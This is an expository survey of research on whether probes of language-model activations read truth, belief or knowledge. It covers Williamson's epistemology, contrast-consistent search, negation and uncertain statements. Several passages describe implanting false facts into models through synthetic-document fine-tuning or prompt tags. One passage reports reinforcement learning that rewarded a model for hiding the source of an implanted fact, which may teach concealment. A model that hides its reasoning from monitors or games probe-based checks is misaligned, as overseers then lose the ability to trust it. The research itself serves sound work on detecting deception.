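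Williamson claims that there is a mental state that someone is in exactly when they know φ. One reason is that knowing resembles other attitudes that everyone counts as mental. People can regret or remember only what is true, just as they can know only what is true, and it would be strange if fearing were a mental state but regretting were not. Williamson also proposes that knowing is the most general factive mental state, so anyone who sees or remembers that it rained also knows that it rained.

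Williamson distinguishes believing truly from knowing. He compares believing truly with believing that it is raining while Rome burns. The belief is a mental state, but neither the rain nor the fire in Rome is part of it. Knowing entails believing truly, but on this view knowing is not a belief with truth added. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but nothing can be added to "coloured" to get "red" except being red itself.

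Williamson argues that people often can't tell what mental state they are in. This is his reply to the objection that knowing can't be a mental state, because the citizen can't tell that he has stopped knowing who is President. Someone may feel indifferent about a match until their disappointment at the result shows that they had been hoping the other side would win. A member of a religious sect may think he believes that the world will end next year, yet refuse to cash in his pension.

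A sceptic might also argue that the citizen's mental state is the same before and after the shooting, so if he lacks knowledge afterwards, he lacked it before. Williamson answers that the two situations only seem the same to the citizen. His knowledge has changed, and a change in knowledge is a change in mental state.

This answer also leaves no hope for a factive probe. When Lincoln dies, the citizen's mental state changes even though nothing inside the citizen's head changes. So mental states in Williamson's sense can depend on things that no brain scan would show, and a language model's could depend on things that are not in its activations.

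*Williamson's proof of the primeness of mental states* makes this more precise. It defines a property as narrow if it is the same in all situations that are internally alike, and environmental if it is the same in all situations that are externally alike. A composite property combines a narrow one with an environmental one, and any property that is not composite is prime. A probe score is narrow, since it depends only on the activation. If beliefs are narrow, believing truly that it is raining is composite, and a researcher could detect it by reading the belief from the model and checking whether it is raining.

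If knowing is prime, even these two checks would not be enough. Suppose a model reads one of two news feeds and comes to believe, correctly, that a bridge is open.

- On Monday, feed A is accurate and feed B is a fake that always reports the bridge as open. The model reads feed A.
- On Tuesday, feed A is the fake and feed B is accurate. The model reads feed B.

The model knows on both days that the bridge is open. If its internal state from Monday were combined with the surroundings from Tuesday, it would have read feed A, which is the fake, and its belief would be true only by luck. The state and the surroundings each come from a case of knowledge, but the combination is not one. So whether the model knows depends on how its internal state is connected to the world, and one can't establish that by examining the two separately.

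A probe for knowledge in this sense would need as input the model's activations, the facts, and how those facts reached the model. Such a system might be factive, but only because someone had already checked whether the sentence was true.

Williamson's account remains controversial. *Has Williamson's Claim that Knowledge Is the most General Factive Mental State* (2021) reviews two kinds of objection, one based on factive states that are supposedly not knowledge and the other on supposed knowledge without belief. The outcome makes little difference for probes, because knowledge depends on more than the activations whether it is a mental state, as Williamson holds, or a belief that meets further conditions, as the traditional view holds.

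### Why accuracy on settled facts is not enough

A probe can still look factive in a test because researchers mostly use settled facts that the model has probably learned, and the model's beliefs about those facts are true.

If every training sentence has the same label for "true" as for "believed by the model", training a probe for truth is the same as training one for belief, because logistic regression gives the same w and b in both cases. The probe is also equally accurate for truth and for belief on any new sentences where the two agree.

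The problem is almost as bad when the model's beliefs match the truth imperfectly. Suppose a model has the right belief about 990 of 1,000 statements and the wrong one about the other ten. A probe that tracked truth perfectly would score 100%, and one that tracked the model's beliefs perfectly would score 99%. A real probe with an accuracy of 97% could be an imperfect version of either. The two perfect probes would disagree only on the ten statements the model has wrong, so only those statements can distinguish them.

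Herrmann and Levinstein add that other properties also coincide with truth on usable data, such as being accepted by scientists, or being true and easy to verify online. They still recommend testing accuracy first, just as someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language would start with obvious matters, such as whether there are chairs in the room, and assume that the speaker is mostly right about them. Testing accuracy is a sensible way to find a candidate for belief, but it can't show which of these properties the probe has found.

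*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple game to study complete agreement between two possible labels, which it calls "perfect aliasing." The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1. Under the rules, the model should report the true bit to an ally and the opposite bit to a rival. The true bit and the answer the rules prescribe are the same on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be measuring either one.

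Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing the game well until it lied on every rival trial in the test. The probe trained on the ally trials then ranked the rival trials almost perfectly backwards. Its AUROC, the probability that a random trial with bit 1 gets a higher score than a random trial with bit 0, averaged 0.006 over three training runs, where guessing would give 0.5. A probe trained on both kinds of trial reached 1.000 on the same activations, so they still contained the true bit. That probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of separating the labels.

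In another model, Llama-3.1-8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that both perfectly classified new ally trials, where the labels agree. On the same rival trials, where the labels differ, one probe had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Perfect accuracy on ally trials therefore did not indicate how either probe would perform on rival trials.

The game separates truth from the prescribed answer, but not from belief. The prompt states the bit, so the probes may have just detected a stored copy of it. To separate truth from belief, researchers need false sentences that a model accepts. Ordinary misconceptions would work, but it is hard to know in advance which ones a model has, so several teams have implanted false facts.

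### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and measured how deeply the model came to believe them. They sorted the facts into four classes by how plausible the model should have found them beforehand.

| Class | Facts | Example | Conflict with what the model had learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the training cutoff | 5 | Syrian forces crushed an uprising against Assad in December 2024 | None |
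| Before the training cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of one recent event |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Specialist knowledge |
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square | Basic science or history |

For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, then compared three ways of implanting the fact.

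- **Prompting.** Another model, Claude, wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions that come before the conversation. The team used the most effective one.
- **Mechanistic editing.** A method called AlphaEdit changed selected weights so that the model would link a subject to a new object, such as cake baking to 450°F instead of 350°F.
- **Synthetic document fine-tuning.** The team trained the model further on 40,000 artificial news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

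To measure generality, they tested whether the model used a fact when the task didn't mention it. A model given the false baking temperature might have to write code for a smart oven, answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Mechanistic editing did badly on these tests, while prompting and document fine-tuning did well except with some egregious facts.

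Facts implanted by fine-tuning on documents withstood challenges better than facts implanted by prompting. The team told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the implanted fact, and had a second model argue against the fact over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the fact. In one example, the prompted model said that Kansas voters had defeated the amendment, while the fine-tuned model still said that it had passed by 52% to 48%. In separate tests on Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of extra reasoning hardly weakened the facts implanted with documents.

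Slocum and colleagues then trained a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements about unrelated topics, using activations from layer 35. They applied it to questions with two answers, one that matched the implanted fact and one that matched reality. When prompting or document fine-tuning had implanted the fact, the probe usually classed the false answer as true and the true answer as false, except for the most egregious facts.

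The researchers trained the probe to detect truth, checked that it worked on other simple statements, and then got high scores for sentences they knew to be false. This directly refutes factivity, whether or not the model believed those sentences.

Showing that the probe reads belief is harder, because that requires separate evidence of what the model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that when researchers implant a belief by fine-tuning a model on documents, they have to check whether it took hold in essentially the same ways as they would check any other belief. The behavioural tests provide some of this evidence. When plausible facts were implanted with documents, the model acted on them, defended them and represented them as true.

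For prompted facts, the probe classed the false answer as true, although the model often dropped that answer when challenged in the robustness tests. When the team repeated the probe test and told the model to distrust its training, the scores fell more for prompted facts than for fine-tuned ones. The probe therefore seems to track what the model accepts in the current context, like the momentary beliefs that Yang and Jia describe. However, the historical characters that Sturgeon and colleagues studied barely changed the probe's output, so not every prompt or persona has this effect.

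### Looking for traces of the implant

A standard probe, trained on unrelated true and false statements, might miss some way in which the activations still mark implanted falsehoods. To check, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics without implanted facts. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each topic. They call this adversarial probing because it looks for any shared direction that would expose the implants.

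The adversarial probes identified most of the implanted falsehoods, including the egregious ones. They failed on all five facts from after the training cutoff and on three of the five from before it, which the team had implanted with documents. The direction that separated truth from falsehood on other topics did not distinguish those eight from truths. A more complicated probe might still have found a difference, but the result is what we would expect from the argument about activations. When a model has no evidence against a claim and thousands of documents in favour of it, little would cause the model to represent the claim differently from a truth.

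The egregious falsehoods may have remained distinguishable because the model never fully accepted them. Its training data contain a huge amount of physics that depends on the inverse square law, and 40,000 documents may not be enough to override it. Consistent with this, after fine-tuning on the gravity claim, the model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Across all 24 facts, plausibility, measured by the probability that the original model gave to the false answer, accounted for about 60% of the variation in most measures of success.

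Another explanation is that the probe detected something about the documents rather than disbelief. Slocum and colleagues investigated this with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. People can often interpret a feature from the texts that activate it. The team compared the direction of an adversarial probe with each feature's direction and examined the 20 closest matches.

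Some matches were what one would expect from a truth probe. Features for conspiracy theories and for false claims about geography and history pointed towards "false". So did a feature for impossible scenarios, such as floating an elephant with helium balloons, which suggests that the model may represent some implanted facts as hypothetical. But features for normal or conventional things also pointed towards "true". The artificial documents use words for surprise much more often than ordinary web pages, so the probe may partly have detected that the implanted facts came from surprising texts.

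The 20 implanted true facts were meant to control for this, since they also came from artificial documents. When the team left them out of the training set, the probe detected more of the false facts from before the cutoff, so the documents evidently leave a trace of their own. Slocum and colleagues warn that distinguishing an implanted fact from a genuine one does not mean the model disbelieves it. Both explanations are probably partly right for the egregious facts. Surprising documents alone would not explain why the model also rejected these facts in conversation, but the robustness tests do not show how much of the probe's success came from that rejection.

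### A model that accepts facts from its prompt

Document fine-tuning needs a new training run for every fact or set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. They wrote artificial documents about many false facts, put each fact in the tag before its own documents, and trained the model to predict the documents. They also included some true facts and ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They then tested the model on facts absent from training.

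Sutradhar and Roger use "believes" to mean only that a model behaves as if a fact were true. Their main measure, the belief rate, is the share of answers in which the model acts on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B was 0.09 before training, 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. This suggests that the model learned a general habit of accepting what the tag contains. The habit was weaker under pressure. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on the facts about 90% of the time but usually named the prompt as its source, so its belief rate was at most 0.2.

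To look for hidden disbelief, they used the Jacobian lens, a tool that Gurnee and colleagues presented in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It translates an activation from a middle layer into the words that it makes more likely in the output. For each layer l, researchers estimate a matrix J_l that approximates how a small change in the activation h_l would change the final layer. They then apply the model's own last step, which turns final activations into a score for every token:

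token scores = U · norm(J_l h_l)

where norm rescales the vector and U is the matrix that the model uses to score tokens.

Sutradhar and Roger counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens meant something like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. They averaged this count over layers 16 to 28 at the point where the model had just finished reading the tag. If a model repeats a claim it takes to be false, such words should rank near the top even when they are absent from its answer. Unlike a truth probe, this measure doesn't need sentences labelled true or false.

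| Model | False fact in the tag | True fact in the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| After training on tagged facts | 0.013 | 0.010 |

The original model evidently represented the false facts as false. After training, almost no sign of this remained, and false facts looked nearly the same as true ones. The low count might also mean that training had changed the activations so much that the lens no longer worked. To test this, Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model, and the results hardly changed.

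Other checks make the result harder to interpret. When the researchers put false statements in the prompt without the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. Training had therefore made falsity words rarer for false statements in general, not just for those the model had learned to accept. Across 80 facts, the count was also almost uncorrelated (0.03) with how often the model kept to a fact after two challenges. A lack of falsity words is thus some evidence that a model accepts a claim, but weaker evidence for any particular claim than the table might suggest.

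Sutradhar and Roger then added a round of reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. The belief rate rose further. The correlation between the falsity count and the model's persistence also became clearer, at −0.37, so facts with more falsity words were now less likely to survive a challenge. But Sutradhar and Roger warn that this training makes their tests harder to trust. The reward was almost the same as the belief rate, so the model could earn it by learning not to mention the tag, without accepting the fact any more than before. Rewarding a model for high scores on a truth probe would carry the same risk, because training could change the activations that the probe reads without changing the model's beliefs or the facts.

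## Consistency under negation, and statements on which the model has no view

A probe's scores might behave like beliefs even though the probe cannot guarantee truth. The consistency axiom, Bφ → ¬B¬φ, gives a simple test. A probe that reads belief should not give high scores to both "Toronto is in Canada" and "Toronto is not in Canada". This test needs no human labels, which record the facts rather than what the model believes.

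If a probe fails the test, it may have found something other than belief. Or the model itself may represent both a statement and its negation as true. KD45 would then not describe the model, and commitment might suit it better, since GL allows for systems that prove contradictions.

### Contrast-consistent search

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used the test to train probes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite scores.

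1. Turn each yes-or-no question into two texts, x+ with the answer "Yes" and x− with the answer "No". For example, x+ might be "Are cats mammals? Yes".
2. Record the activation over the last token of each text and normalise it. That means subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation. Without this step, the most obvious difference within each pair would be the answer word.
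3. Compute the scores p(x+) and p(x−) with the usual formula, σ(w·h + b).
4. Adjust w and b to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x+) − (1 − p(x−))]²

confidence loss = min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The consistency loss is zero when the two scores add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by giving every text a score of 0.5, so the confidence loss pushes the lower score in each pair towards zero.

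The questions "Are cats mammals?" and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" illustrate CCS with hypothetical activations that have only two entries. With the answer "Yes", the activations are (4, 1) for cats and (4, −1) for arithmetic. With "No", they are (0, −1) and (0, 1). The first entry reflects only the answer word. Normalisation subtracts the "Yes" average, (4, 0), from the "Yes" activations and the "No" average, (0, 0), from the "No" activations. The pair for cats becomes (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the pair for arithmetic becomes (0, −1) and (0, 1). With w = (0, 3) and b = 0, the cat question scores 0.95 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "No", and the arithmetic question scores 0.05 and 0.95. Both losses are close to zero. CCS then averages p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), which gives 0.95 for cats and 0.05 for arithmetic, so it correctly answers "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second.

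If w were (0, −3), the losses would be just as low and both answers would be wrong. CCS sorts the texts into two groups without showing which group contains the true ones. Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy, so a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets with six models, and left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before each prompt. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered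 questions had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA's accuracy may have dropped because the extra text was unfamiliar, rather than because the model imitated the wrong answers while still having the right ones.

### Why the losses go beyond consistency

Suppose that a score above 0.5 counts as belief. The table gives the losses for several pairs of scores.

| Score for φ | Score for ¬φ | Beliefs | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total | KD45 |
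|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | φ | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Allowed |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Allowed |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Neither | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 | Allowed |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Both | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 | Forbidden |

The consistency axiom rules out only the last row. CCS also penalises the two rows in which the model believes neither φ nor ¬φ. When both scores are low, most of the penalty comes from the consistency loss, and when both are 0.5, all of it comes from the confidence loss. With this cut-off, if the model believes neither statement in a pair, the total loss is at least 0.125, with the minimum at scores of 0.5 and 0.25. If it believes exactly one, the loss can be as close to zero as one likes. CCS therefore trains for opinionatedness (Bφ or B¬φ) as well as consistency.

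Burns and colleagues describe the confidence loss as imposing the law of excluded middle, the law that every statement is either true or false. But that law is about truth rather than belief. In KD45, every believer believes "φ or not φ", because it is a logical truth, but need not believe either φ or ¬φ. For example, Zoe believes that the number of coins in a stranger's pocket is either even or not even, but has no view on which. In terms of arrows, opinionatedness requires that at most one arrow leaves each world. Consistency requires at least one, so an opinionated KD45 believer considers exactly one world possible and has a view on every detail of it.

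Consistency alone is not enough to train a useful probe. A loss that penalised a probe only for giving high scores to both a statement and its negation would be zero for a probe that scored every sentence 0. The loss therefore also has to push the probe to favour one of the two, which does little harm when the model has a view on the question. Burns and colleagues motivate their method with "clear-cut" questions and acknowledge that it works only if the model can and does evaluate the statement. On other questions, the training pushes the probe to report a belief the model may not have.

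The confidence loss also makes the scores unusable as credences. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that a probe that scores a statement 0.6 and its negation 0.4 can always lower its loss by moving the scores to 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the model is. At best, CCS can recover which statements a model believes, but not how strongly it believes them.

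In practice, the confidence loss seems to matter more than the consistency loss. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained CCS probes on Llama-2-7B with one loss at a time. On five datasets where the full method worked well, the confidence loss alone gave 81–100% accuracy and the consistency loss alone gave 60–70%. The gap remained when they used other means to rule out the solution with 0.5 everywhere. They explain that the confidence loss pulls w towards directions along which the activations vary a lot, and that truth is often one of those directions when the statements in each pair differ mainly in truth.

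CCS can fail when the pairs differ in other ways. Its accuracy was close to chance on COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. The direction with the strongest contrast separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, while the next strongest predicted the right answers with 70% accuracy.

### Consistent scores that are not the model's beliefs

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2023) proves that low CCS loss does not show which feature a probe has found. Let h be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Define a probe by p(x+) = h and p(x−) = 1 − h. Its consistency loss is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. Its confidence loss is also 0, because either h or 1 − h is 0. No probe can have a lower loss, yet if h is 1 for an even number of letters, this probe answers "yes" to exactly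 the questions with an even number of letters.

Another theorem covers imperfect probes. For any probe and any other way of answering the questions, there is a new probe that gives those other answers and has the same loss. Wherever the original probe disagrees with those answers, the new probe replaces both scores in the pair, p(x+) and p(x−), with 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−).

This theorem requires a corrected confidence loss, in which the minimum also includes 1 − p(x+) and 1 − p(x−), because the original penalises two high scores more than two low ones. With the correction, the total loss is 0.65 both when the two scores are 0.1 and when they are 0.9, so the method penalises having no view exactly as much as believing a contradiction.

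The theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what happens in practice, mainly on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model.

- **Random words.** They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS should have found whether each review was positive, but its accuracy fell to 50%. Many of the 50 training runs, which differed only in their random starting point, instead identified the added word perfectly.
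- **A stated opinion.** They inserted a sentence saying that a character called Alice thought the review was positive, or that she thought it was negative, again at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and not the sentiment of the review.
- **An implied opinion.** In a task about the topics of texts, Alice answered the example questions correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. Nearly half of the CCS probes then predicted her wrong answers about companies, while doing well on other topics.

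The example of Alice's opinions matters more than the example of the bananas, because opinions are beliefs. If Alice thinks that a review is positive, she does not also think that it is negative. A model that predicts text needs to keep track of what many people believe, and each person's beliefs may be as consistent as the model's own. Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to remain if researchers add further conditions. Adding all the axioms of KD45 would not solve it, because they describe what any believer's beliefs are like and so can't pick out one believer among many.

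Burns had suggested in 2022 that a model may contain only a few features that resemble truth, so researchers could list them all and work out which one represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there are so few, since representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model to predict text from the internet. Their evidence that the probes found Alice's beliefs is not conclusive. They acknowledge that the probe in the experiment with stated opinions could instead have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" in her opinion matched the one in the answer, though that would not be the model's belief about the review either.

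*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes repairing CCS by sorting activations into clusters and normalising each cluster separately, which removes some prominent but irrelevant features. The method can't show which of several consistent sets of opinions belongs to the model, so consistency is more useful for rejecting a candidate set than for finding the right one.

### How an early probe failed on negated sentences

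Probes trained with labels can fail the test too. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell built one of the first truth probes, a small neural network with three hidden layers. They trained it on true and false statements about five topics and tested it on a sixth. According to *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025), they used activations from five layers of OPT-6.7B and Llama 2-7B. The six topics together had 6,084 statements, such as "Scandium has the atomic number of 21", and few contained a negation.

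Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the probe for LLaMA 30B and tested it on negated versions of some of the statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives ranges because they used three late layers.

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements, no negations in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after training on the originals and on negations from the other topic | 53–60% | 57–63% |

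A probe that ignored the word "not" would have classed about 18% of the negated scientific facts correctly, so this probe was affected by negation but did not handle it properly. If a probe is right about a sentence and wrong about its negation, it has given both the same verdict. Assuming that the negated facts were typical of the whole set, this happened in at least 42% of pairs. In each of those pairs, the probe classed both sentences as true, which violates consistency, or both as false, which violates opinionatedness.

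Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on these sentences and their negations. The losses were very low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. In one layer, the average score was 0.99 for sentences without a negation and 0.01 for sentences with one, a difference that normalisation should have removed but did not. The probe's scores were almost perfectly consistent and opinionated, but reading them as beliefs would mean that the model believes nearly every sentence without a "not".

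### Truth and polarity

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) later gave a better account of why negation causes trouble. It argued that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace. One direction separates true from false sentences whether or not they contain a negation. The other also separates them, but the true and false sides are reversed for negated sentences.

*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, computes the two directions from four versions of each fact. Let t_A be the average activation of true affirmative sentences minus that of false affirmative ones, and let t_N be the same difference for negated sentences. The general truth direction is proportional to t_A + t_N, and the polarity direction is proportional to t_A − t_N.

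Suppose that the four kinds of sentence have these activations:

| Sentence | Activation | Score with w = (2, 4) | Score with w = (4, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. (true) | (1, 2) | 10 | 4 |
| Paris is in Japan. (false) | (−1, −2) | −10 | −4 |
| Paris is not in Japan. (true) | (1, −2) | −6 | 4 |
| Paris is not in France. (false) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −4 |

Here t_A = (2, 4) and t_N = (2, −4). A probe trained only on affirmative sentences by the difference of means gets w = t_A = (2, 4), which misclassifies both negated sentences. Adding t_A and t_N gives (4, 0), which classifies all four sentences correctly. The second entry is positive for both sentences about France, so it reflects whether Paris is in France, whether the sentence affirms or denies it. A probe that mixes the two directions can easily score below 50% on negated sentences, as Levinstein and Herrmann's did.

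Schouten and Bloem replicated the finding in Llama-2-7B without using truth labels. They used statements that put a city in the right or wrong country, each with and without a negation. One direction clearly separated true sentences from false ones, whether or not they were negated. A second separated sentences by whether the statement was true before any "not" was added, and a third separated negated sentences from affirmative ones.

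Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute probes' failures on negated statements to the model rather than the probe. They trained four kinds of simple probe on affirmative statements about six topics and measured their AUROC on the negated versions. The table gives the number of topics on which the probes transferred.

| Model | Topics passed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
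| Llama-2-7B, base and chat versions | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct versions | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

In the more capable models, the choice of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that weaker models do not represent truth consistently under negation, so even a good probe would fail on them. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass, and a probe only slightly better than guessing would violate the consistency axiom constantly.

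The failure of Llama-2-7B is also hard to reconcile with the results of Schouten and Bloem, who found a general truth direction in that model for one of the same topics. Part of the reason may be that they read layer 16, while Bao and colleagues read layers 12 and 13 of the two versions. Another explanation, from the two-dimensional account, is that a probe trained only on affirmative sentences learns a mixture of the general and polarity directions. Its failure on negated sentences therefore doesn't show that the general direction is missing. Larger models do improve, but this may be because the general direction becomes stronger relative to the polarity direction, rather than because it first appears in those models.

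Bao and colleagues also trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on pairs of affirmative statements joined by "and" or "or". The probes transferred on every topic by the same lenient standard, but they did noticeably worse with "or" on three topics.

### When the question contains the negation

A model's answers can be inconsistent even if its internal state is consistent. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) had four models answer questions from four datasets and then judge their own answers. A difference-of-means probe had an AUROC of 0.815 when trained on activations from just before the model replied to "Is the proposed answer correct?". The AUROC fell to 0.650 when they changed "correct" to "incorrect". At that point the model is about to write "Yes" or "No", and the negated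 question reverses what those words mean, so the probe had apparently picked up the coming reply as well as the judgment.

To separate the two, Jang and colleagues gave a model the same answer to judge under different instructions and subtracted one activation from the other. Since the answer being judged was the same, the differences reflected only how the model had to reply. They collected the main directions of these differences, typically about eight, as the columns of a matrix E, and removed them from the probe:

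w′ = (I − EEᵀ)w

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The new probe reached 0.802 on the negated question. Finding E took no labels and no examples of this question, although it did use negated questions from other tasks. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the same procedure raised the AUROC from 0.504 to 0.827.

The problem hardly appeared in the middle layers. Halfway through the network, the original probe scored 0.786 on the plain question and 0.783 on the negated one, while nine-tenths of the way through it scored 0.813 and 0.632. A probe near the output may therefore fail a consistency test because of what the model is about to write. Jang and colleagues also looked at cases in which a model's replies to the two questions contradicted each other. A probe trained on the model's replies to the plain question could still predict those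 replies from the activations under the negated question, with an AUROC of 0.953. The model's judgment on the plain question evidently remained readable, though this doesn't show which of the two replies the model believed.

### Measuring contradictions directly

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, keep the CCS losses but add measures of how well the resulting scores fit together. Their statements are about social groups and other sensitive subjects, so they test whether a model separates harmful claims from safe ones, not whether it represents facts. Each pair has a safe and a harmful statement, and each statement appears once with "Yes" and once with "No". If s and t are the scores for the safe and the harmful statement with "Yes", and s′ and t′ are the scores with "No", then

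contradiction index = s·t + s′·t′

Let s′ = 1 − s and t′ = 1 − t. If s = 0.85 and t = 0.88, the index is 0.77, because the model seems to accept both statements. If s = 0.92 and t = 0.14, the index is 0.20. Another measure, polar consistency, tests whether the model rejects a statement's opposite as strongly as it accepts the statement.

The contradiction index comes closer to the consistency axiom than the CCS losses do. If the model had no view and all four scores were 0.1, the index would be only 0.02. But the CCS losses push the scores for "Yes" and "No" to add up to 1, so training discourages four low scores. Some of the pairs are rival claims rather than strict negations, so a model could reject both claims without contradicting itself.

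Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters, using 1,244 statements of mixed kinds and 1,250 that differed only by a negation. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the contradiction index by 0.32 on average, compared with a difference of 0.07 between the two sets of real statements. The measures therefore respond to the meaning of "not", rather than only to an extra word. The comparison included only layers that separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5% accuracy, about half the layers in the larger models.

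### Statements that the model neither believes nor disbelieves

A probe that can output only "true" or "false" must give one of those labels to a sentence about an unknown city. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, trace this to three flawed assumptions in earlier work.

- **Truth and falsehood are opposite ends of one line.** On this assumption, little support for a statement means strong support for its negation. But a model may have little support for either.
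- **Human labels match what the model has learned.** "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model that never read about Bissau may have no view on it. A score of 0.5 could then mean that the model is uncertain or that the probe is poor.
- **The last token carries the information.** In "The city of Riga is in Latvia", the claim is complete at "Latvia", and the model need not carry a verdict forward to the full stop.

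They put a statement φ in the class "neither" if the model's support for φ is below one threshold and its support for ¬φ is below another. If support above the threshold counts as belief, this is the formula

¬Bφ ∧ ¬B¬φ

where ∧ means "and". KD45 allows this whenever the believer considers one world possible in which φ is true and another in which it is false. The formula also means the same for φ and for ¬φ, so a probe that puts a statement in this class should put its negation there too. Provability leaves the same gap, since arithmetic proves neither Gödel's sentence nor its negation.

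Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad present the class as part of a three-valued logic, but it does not need a third truth value. The statement that Bissau is in Congo is either true or false, and the model has no belief about which it is. KD45 can express this lack of belief while treating every statement as true or false.

To test the idea, they assembled about 22,700 affirmative and negated statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" class they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", since no model could have learned anything about them. Their probe, sAwMIL, uses multiple-instance learning, which labels groups of examples rather than single examples. Here each group is a sentence, and the examples are its tokens.

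1. Train a linear classifier on the assumption that at least one token in each true sentence carries a signal for "true", and that no token in any other sentence does.
2. Keep the highest-scoring tokens in the true sentences as positive examples, but only if they belong to the part that completes the claim, such as "Latvia". Relabel all other tokens as negative.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the relabelled tokens.
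4. Do the same for "false" and "neither", and combine the three classifiers into one that gives a probability for each class.

Conformal prediction then turns the probabilities into a set of possible labels. It uses held-out statements with known labels to decide how well a label must fit to be included. With a target of 90%, the set will contain the correct label for at least 90% of new statements of the same kind. A set with one label is a confident verdict, and a set with several indicates uncertainty.

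Across 16 models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified statements about the invented cities and medicines as true or false, even with conformal prediction added. They also did worse on new topics. sAwMIL transferred best and worked about as well on whole sentences as on the last token. Asking the models directly was unreliable because they tended to overuse one answer, as when Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct answered "false" too often.

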